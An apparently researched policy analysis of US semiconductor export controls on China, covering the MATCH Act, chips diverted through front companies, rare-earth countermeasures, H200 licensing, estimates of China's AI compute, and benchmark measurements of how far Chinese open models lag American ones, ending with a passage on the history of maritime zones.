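The Netherlands extended its restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023, and in September 2024 it took over from the United States the licensing of two older models. Chinese chipmakers could still buy many other machines. They spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to the House committee, and five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among those suppliers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

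China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The Hindustan Times article gives a smaller increase, from about 15% to 40%, because it counts all of ASML's equipment sales, including EUV machines that China cannot buy. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Much of this trade was legal because many of the restrictions apply only to particular Chinese factories. A supplier could sell a machine to a factory that made ordinary chips for cars, and nobody outside China could easily check whether the machine stayed there. Members of the House have complained that US inspection visits can take months to arrange and that Chinese security staff escort the inspectors.

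American and allied rules also differ on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that US toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. These machines need constant repairs, replacement parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing would affect the machines China already has, whereas a ban on new sales limits how fast its chip industry can grow.

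A servicing ban would not stop those machines immediately. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories were using second-hand components and engineers from other companies to upgrade older ASML machines, well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. Without ASML's help, the factories would probably have more breakdowns and spoiled chips, though nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

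### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to force the allies to close these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that this version would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China. It would also name five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and presume refusal of licences for equipment, spare parts and technical support going to any of their factories. An earlier draft also banned certain etching machines throughout China, but lawmakers dropped that part.

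The allies would first get a chance to adopt equivalent rules. According to amuse on X, the Senate version allows 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90, while the House version allows 240. If an ally still refuses, the Commerce Department would have to apply US law to its companies, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. ASML would then need an American licence to sell a Dutch machine to China because the machine depends on American technology.

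The Senate version requires officials to certify first that the ally has not aligned its rules, that diplomatic options are exhausted and that further delay would cause material harm. A president who wants to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could presumably tell officials not to certify this. The bill would therefore limit the president's discretion less than both its supporters and its critics suggest.

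The Dutch government objects to the bill, much as European governments objected during the pipeline dispute of 1982. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. He has said that if the bill passes, his government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The European Commission has also called on Congress to scrap the bill.

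The US government has real power over ASML, which makes its machines' light sources in San Diego and needs other American parts. But Intel and TSMC's American factories need ASML's machines, so cutting the company off completely would also stop the expansion of chipmaking in the United States. The threat of a cutoff works best if ASML gives in before the government has to carry it out.

The Hindustan Times article argues that the bill would hurt Western companies and do little to slow China. Toolmakers use revenue from China to fund the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. If ASML withdrew its engineers, a Chinese lithography company might hire them and reverse-engineer the machines.

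The argument about research budgets has become weaker since 2024. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company has less to lose than it did at the height of the Chinese buying spree. But a ban on new sales would now come after Chinese factories had bought many of the machines they wanted. Most of the allies' remaining influence is in servicing, and Congress has weakened that part of the bill. Eastland reports that the bill would require foreign companies to get US permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier version would have banned such work outright.

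By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, but the bill had not yet passed and the administration could still ask for changes. The administration had reportedly asked Congress earlier to limit the MATCH Act to equipment for advanced chips.

### Chips ordered through front companies

A Chinese designer does not need its own lithography machines if a foreign foundry will make its chips. Huawei has been unable to order from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found that TSMC had made its main computing die. According to the House committee, Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered nearly three million of these dies as its own product and diverted them to Huawei.

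The newer Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so three million dies could make up to 1.5 million processors, before packaging losses and assuming Huawei could get enough memory. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. One customer may therefore have obtained more computing dies through false orders than China could produce in several years. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

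A foundry is fairly easy to deceive because it can make the silicon without knowing what the finished product will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explains that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance even if the foundry does analyse it. The customer can also have another company package the dies, joining them into a much more powerful chip. BIS had earlier warned foundries to be suspicious of chips that had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the US performance limits.

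In January 2025 BIS therefore shifted the burden of proof by making foundries presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted. It based the test on two things that a manufacturer can check: the production process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can confirm between them. The rule originally offered these ways out:

- BIS has approved the designer, so the foundry may rely on the designer's own description of the chip.
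- The designer counts as authorised. At first this covered any designer based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, without a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, if it agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Somewhat higher limits apply in later years to packages without HBM.

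Under the rule as published, a designer that wanted to count as authorised after 13 April 2026 also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied. An honest start-up could therefore lose its status because BIS was slow to process its application.

The House committee points out that a Chinese designer could keep a chip just under 30 billion transistors, or leave out the HBM, and still get a foreign foundry to make it even if it exceeds the US performance limits. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the remaining ways to avoid the controls for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster notes that the options a foundry loses depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

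This makes a front company in China much less useful. A better-disguised one in Taiwan or Europe, with local directors and a hidden Chinese customer, could still pass as an ordinary chip designer. The reports to BIS should help expose such a company if officials compare its orders with its real sales, because a company that sells few products would find it hard to explain an order for three million dies.

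### Rare earths and the reach of Chinese law

China can also withhold supplies. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, for example in the strong magnets of electric motors and precision machines. Few companies outside China can separate and refine them, although the metals themselves are not especially rare. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan paused production because they had run out of magnets.

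On 9 October 2025, ten days after the US Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much wider controls. A Japanese company that used Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth, to make magnets for a Dutch machine builder would have needed a licence from Beijing to sell them if the dysprosium made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual US threshold for foreign-made goods is 25%. China also planned to review applications case by case when the materials were for making chips of 14 nanometres or below, and to refuse licences to foreign military users and any subsidiaries in which they held a stake of 50% or more.

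These rules resembled the American ones closely enough to make it awkward for Washington to call them illegitimate. They would also have had the same weakness, because Chinese officials cannot inspect a magnet factory in Osaka and would have had to rely on the company's reports and the threat of cutting off its supply. China suspended the rules on foreign-made goods before they took effect.

Under a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping after their summit in South Korea, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, and China suspended its October controls. Both suspensions were to last a year but now run until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The licence requirements of April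 2025 were not part of the October package and have continued.

China imposed a separate ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after BIS announced new controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment. The ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but China still forbids exports of such goods to the US military, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

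China's position in minerals is strong for now, but China is probably easier to replace as a supplier than ASML. Other countries have deposits and know the basic chemistry, and a company can store years' worth of gallium in a warehouse. The main obstacle is price, because investors hesitate to pay for a refinery if China may lift its restrictions and sell the same metal for less. Each extension of the truce therefore helps manufacturers now but makes it harder to finance the refineries that would free them from Chinese suppliers.

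### Controls that can be traded away

The truce gave Washington something in return for the Affiliates Rule. According to amuse on X, Beijing suspended its rare-earth controls, issued general licences for several critical minerals and restored exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers. Its parent was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule extended the US restrictions to Nexperia. BIS had written the rule to stop evasion by subsidiaries, but within weeks it had disrupted an ally's car industry. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, China blocked the company's exports, and carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages.

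The newsletter concludes that presidents should keep the freedom to make deals with other governments. For example, if the Dutch offered to immediately stop servicing the most advanced Chinese factories, Trump could loosen the rules on older ones in return. The MATCH Act would instead set a standard that the Dutch had to meet, which would give them less reason to offer anything else.

That argument considers only one negotiation at a time. Whenever the Dutch government adopts an American control, ASML loses sales and the Netherlands risks Chinese retaliation. If Washington later trades away its own control in a deal over soybeans or minerals, the Netherlands will have made that sacrifice for nothing. An ally that expects this will delay adopting the control or ask for something in advance. A control fixed in law would give allies more assurance that the United States will keep it, although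 Congress can change the law and presidents can enforce it weakly.

Trading controls for concessions also rewards each side for creating new ones. A government can offer to lift a new control at the next summit, even if it never expected the control to last. China may have written its October rules partly for this purpose, though Beijing described them as protecting national security. Likewise, if Washington will suspend a rule in return for minerals, foreign courts and trade partners can reasonably ask how essential that rule was to US security.

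BIS can restore the Affiliates Rule in a day, but it cannot recover goods that subsidiaries of listed companies bought during the suspension. American companies can likewise stockpile Chinese minerals while the truce lasts. The side that makes better use of the truce to build stocks and develop substitutes will be in a stronger position in January 2027.

### The H200 licences

Washington has also traded access to the chips themselves. BIS has reviewed sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case since January 2026. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need. Their total shipments to China may not exceed half of their shipments to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its users and keep unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

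Because the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory, the US government can also collect a 25% import tariff on them. It probably taxes them as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that these conditions would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. Tang and Tran doubt that BIS could enforce the conditions on resale and remote use once the chips were in China. The House committee adds that every H200 uses memory and packaging capacity that American buyers also want, and both were scarce in 2026.

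Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But a chip can enter China lawfully only if both governments allow it, and Beijing set a much lower limit. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy some H200s to train models but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000, about a fifth of what the American conditions allowed. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to the anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

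NVIDIA's accounts are hard to reconcile with that stockpile. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. At $23,000 a chip, the price in the Hao Global smuggling case, $2.4 billion would buy about 104,000 chips. NVIDIA may have recorded other sales in different quarters or may be waiting for delivery to record them, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high.

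On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought NVIDIA wanted to reassure American regulators after the scandal over its chief executive. Beijing's refusal to admit more chips would also be enough to explain the halt.

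Chinese companies themselves wanted more chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing appears to have accepted the shortage so that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers. That undercuts the main commercial argument for the licences, that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology.

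Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that comply with the US limits and need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Congress may now limit which chips the administration can approve for sale to China. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the MATCH Act, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

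### How many AI chips China makes

Turning away H200s makes sense for Beijing only if Chinese factories can eventually replace them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the permitted H200s would be more than double the number of comparable chips made by Chinese factories in 2026, which implies Chinese output of fewer than 500,000. That would still be a large increase on 2025 if Huawei made no more than the 200,000 that US officials estimated. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 estimate covers only Huawei.

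SMIC makes Huawei's newer Ascend 950 on DUV machines. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, at about 40%, compared with a usual 80% at more advanced factories, so each good chip uses about twice as much factory time and silicon. SMIC can make up for this with more machines and public money. It has more trouble improving the chips, and David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese manufacturers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

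Memory may be just as serious a limit. CXMT was not yet mass-producing HBM when the House committee wrote its report, so Huawei depended largely on stockpiles and imports. If that continues, better yields at SMIC would produce more computing dies but not many more finished AI processors.

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market depends heavily on which chips are counted and how. Suppose Chinese factories make 500,000 advanced chips in 2026 and Beijing admits 200,000 H200s, the upper limits of the two estimates. Chinese chips would then make up 71% of the total number. If each had 60% of the performance of an H200, as DeepSeek's researchers found for the Ascend 910C relative to the H100, they would provide 60% of the computing power. Including the RTX cards and the smuggled chips would sharply lower both shares, and neither share counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

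## Do the controls slow the countries they target?

To succeed, US controls must leave China short of chips, the shortage must make Chinese AI less capable, and that difference in capability must serve the controls' purpose. There is less evidence about each step than about the one before it.

### How much computing power China has

Every recent estimate gives China a small share of the world's AI computing power, though the estimates count different things:

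| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from customs records | Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Chips that companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71% (five largest companies only) | Just over 5% |
| MUFG | AI computing power by country, 2025–26 | 75% | 15% |

The figures by location come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include chips that China makes itself. The Chinese ownership figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a report by the bank MUFG, draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) calls its figures for China lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

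Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's total to about 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has that much.

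ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure, about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need. The author's colleague counted the supply of chips and got nearly the same number, and neither saw the other's result beforehand. The author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

Rented chips are the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Added to the 1.7 million, the low figure would give China about 12% of the world total and the high figure more than half. The high figure is an upper bound on what could be available to them, not a likely amount. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.2 million in November 2026 is much closer to the low figure.

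### Did the controls cause the shortage?

NVIDIA's accounts show the effect of the controls most clearly. The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. In the quarter ending in July, NVIDIA sold none in China and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Smugglers supplied more powerful chips in place of some of the missing H20s, but at a higher price.

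Chinese developers also blame the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model says that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computation to train it. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders played down their prospects in January 2026. That month Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power.

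These speakers would all like more chips, and a shortage is a convenient explanation for a weaker model. Huawei has the opposite incentive because it sells competing chips. Geopolitechs reports that a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions.

Prices are better evidence than either. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, so buyers could not get as many as they wanted. But Beijing caused part of that shortage by holding back H200s that Washington had approved for sale.

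Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. They would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without US controls. The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, but nobody appears to have separated their effect from the effects of Beijing's import policy and American companies' larger budgets.

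### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models are now mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date when the world's leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

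That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

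Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and American companies do not always release their best models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag with a method borrowed from exam marking. It assumes that:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

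CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked level with American models only two months older. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

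The tests may also underrate Chinese models. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple set-ups rather than with the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

### The cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only skills useful for cyberattacks. It reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

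The simulated network has no active defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may slightly underrate them. Two closed models had made unusually large gains in April 2026, and the institute warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match those gains.

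Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released that July, trailed the leading American models in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked it to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

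The testers could run only a few evaluations of Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot AI hosted it, and the model's overall cyber score rests on the browser test alone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models can do at their best. An ordinary customer would get less help from them.

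By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. The results side by side:

| Test, 2026 | Models and subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the strict definition |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, simulated attack | 7 months |
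| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3, cyber | Well behind, but no figure in months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

The measured gap with American models depends on the skill tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level with a six-month-old American model in general ability and a four-month-old one in cyber skills.

### Does less computing power mean weaker models?

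A developer that follows the leaders needs far less computing power than the leaders did. Epoch AI lists both training operations and scores for some models:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
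| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. The ratio is uncertain because Epoch AI rates both American figures as speculative. It also excludes experiments before the final run and any compute another company used on a model whose answers the developer copied. But no plausible correction would make the two training runs equal.

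A model's score also doesn't measure how many people can use it. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times as many copies to answer customers, write software or look for flaws in other people's networks. It can also try more ideas for its next model. The lag figures don't include either advantage, so they probably understate what China loses from having fewer chips.

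### What a lag does and does not prove

The effect of the controls is a difference between two lags, and researchers can observe only one:

effect of the controls = lag with controls − lag without controls

The controls' effect is the difference between how far behind Chinese developers are and how far behind they would have been without the controls. Even a one-year lag could be due entirely to other causes. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If they would have been five months behind anyway because they had less money, the controls added one month. If they would have drawn level, the controls added six months, and if they would have led by three months, the controls added nine.

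There is no useful period before the controls from which to estimate what the lag would have been without them. The first controls came in October 2022 and ChatGPT in November, so Chinese companies have worked under restrictions for practically the whole time developers have competed over such models. Changes in the lag since then don't help much either, because estimates have moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, while the UK institute's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank.

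Distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips all shorten the lag, but none of them shows that chips are unimportant. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak results. That would make sense if a distilled model learns mainly from what appears in the original model's answers, because American companies block many requests for working attacks. With smuggled and rented chips, the problem is weak enforcement, and stricter enforcement might lengthen the lag.

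More efficient methods are harder to interpret as evidence of whether the controls slow a country. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to use less compute, but they would have looked for ways to do so anyway, and they learn from research that American companies and universities publish. American developers can adopt the methods that DeepSeek publishes and use them on many more chips.

The controls also take time to have an effect. DeepSeek-V3 surprised American officials in the winter of 2024–25, but DeepSeek had trained it on H800 chips, which the 2022 thresholds allowed. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the stricter thresholds that replaced them.

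### Does a lag serve the aim?

BIS justified the October 2022 controls by China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. If the aim is to stay ahead, a six-month lag counts as success. But such a lag does little to keep useful models from the Chinese military, which can download the best open model from a few months earlier and run it on a few servers. The controls do more to limit uses that need a lot of computing power, such as analysing video from millions of cameras.

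UK AISI suggests that defenders with access to the best closed models could also use the lag to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag's value depends on how quickly they work, because a lead of several months does not protect users whose software has not yet been updated. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

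### Time or substitutes?

Supporters of the controls argue that a partial shortage still gains time, and that relaxing the controls would waste it. McGuire calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could then build some of the world's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the current computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of that at the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

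The reply is that delay is temporary and has value only if somebody uses it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the Western committee that coordinated export controls during the Cold War delayed its adversaries' acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. McGuire's case is still strong on the amount of computing power at stake, but weaker on what the United States gains from each month of delay. That gain depends on whether American companies and agencies use the month to do something they could not do later.

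Opponents say the controls speed up the growth of a rival industry. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, and Epoch AI attributes this to the halt in official NVIDIA sales. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that Huawei does not need to match NVIDIA's chips one for one if it can join enough weaker chips with fast optical links and large pools of memory.

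Joining weaker chips works but uses more electricity. Huawei's Inner Mongolia site needs 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so it can probably supply the extra power.

Memory is a more serious limit. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing as NVIDIA. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory, it would still reach only about 11%. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next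 few years.

So Chinese chipmakers can take over much of their home market without coming close to NVIDIA's output. The controls are only part of the cause of this shift, along with Beijing's subsidies and its refusal of American chips.

### Leaks and wider limits

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow China, because smugglers get around them, developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, and a country can gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Chatham House does accept that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

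Whether leaks undermine the controls depends on their size. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that China would need to come close to the large American companies. Even its high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents is about 8% of the world total. Rentals could supply far more, and 9 million rented H100-equivalents would make the chip controls nearly pointless. National totals can also mislead, because frontier developers use only a minority of AI chips. If a single Chinese company obtained most of the smuggled chips, it could train a frontier model even while the country as a whole remained short of chips.

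Chatham House proposes adding limits on large training runs, on who may rent chips through the cloud, and on who may use advanced models and for what. Getting around all of these limits is harder than getting around one. ChinaTalk similarly argues for identity checks on cloud customers, saying that without them the US government cannot know how China uses the chips it rents. BIS moved in this direction with its November 2026 rule on remote access. Limits on model access should also make distillation harder.

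These wider limits place more of the burden on friendly countries. The June 2026 directive cut off businesses and governments in allied countries, and Woodward and Rogoyski have since advised such countries to keep open models as a backup. Since the best open models are mostly Chinese, a policy meant to hold China back could bring Chinese developers new users. Chatham House warns that gaps will appear between jurisdictions if countries act alone. Identity checks on large cloud customers seem easier to justify than broad limits on models, because they affect fewer people and would also provide the missing figures on rentals.

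### Evidence that would settle more of it

The most useful missing number is how much computing power Chinese companies rent, broken down by developer. Cloud providers have this number or could calculate it from their billing records, and governments could publish totals without naming customers. A total near 670,000 H100-equivalents would seriously weaken the claim that leaks make the controls futile, while a total of several million would support it.

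Chip rental prices would show how severe the shortage is. If renting the same chip for an hour costs three times as much in Shanghai as in Singapore, after allowing for tariffs and electricity, American or Chinese restrictions are keeping chips out of China. If prices converge while American controls stay in force, either smugglers are meeting the demand or Chinese chips have become good substitutes. Knowing how many finished processors Huawei produces, and where it gets their memory, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

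To measure the controls' effect on capability, testers would need to repeat the same private tests every few months, with the tools each model was built for, and record the computing power used for experiments as well as the final training run. They could also test models from developers that face no chip ban but have less money than the American leaders, such as Mistral in France. If those developers trail by as much as Chinese ones do, money or staff probably explains more of the Chinese lag than the controls do.

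The November 2026 rule will allow a better comparison than any so far once its deadline for licensing existing rentals passes in February 2027. Some Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips, while others mostly use chips in China. If BIS enforces the rule and the first group falls behind the second over the following year, that would be fairly direct evidence that access to chips affects capability. If both groups keep pace with the American leaders, it would be harder to argue that the controls slow Chinese developers.

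## What does the history of unilateral maritime zones show?

The United States has a weak legal claim over foreign resellers of foreign-made chips, and it needs host states' help to catch them. Coastal states had similar problems in the mid-twentieth century, when they claimed fish and oil far outside the waters that other governments recognised as theirs. Foreign fleets often ignored these claims. Yet in 1985 the International Court of Justice called it "incontestable" that the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), an area up to 200 miles wide where a coastal state has sovereign rights over resources, had become part of customary law. A government that wants other states to accept its chip controls might hope for a similar result.

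### Seals, oil and fish

In the nineteenth century, most maritime powers held that a state's authority ended three nautical miles (about 5.6 km) from its coast. Beyond that, anyone could fish, and a ship was subject only to its flag state, the country where it was registered.

The United States challenged this limit after it bought Alaska. Fur seals bred on Alaska's Pribilof Islands, and hunters were killing so many that the herd seemed likely to die out. From 1886, US officers seized British sealing ships well beyond three miles from shore. Britain protested, and the two governments went to arbitration. Sun (2025) recounts in *The Development and Status of the Exclusive Economic Zone* that the Americans claimed a right of protection and property in the seals even far out at sea. In 1893 the tribunal rejected that claim, but at both governments' request it wrote hunting rules for the two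 countries to apply.

The American argument about the seals resembles the foreign direct product rule. In both cases, US officials claimed that something of American origin stayed under American authority after it left American territory. The seal award concerned wild animals and is not a precedent for chips, but the United States got limits on hunting at sea only after Britain had agreed to have them.

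In a proclamation on 28 September 1945, President Truman claimed the natural resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to a coast, as "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control" (Truman, 1945). The New Zealand Evening Post's *Oil Under Sea* (1945) put the area at 750,000 square miles. According to Just Security, Washington needed to "evolve new concepts of maritime territorial limits" to make such a claim, so the proclamation was a deliberate attempt to change the law.

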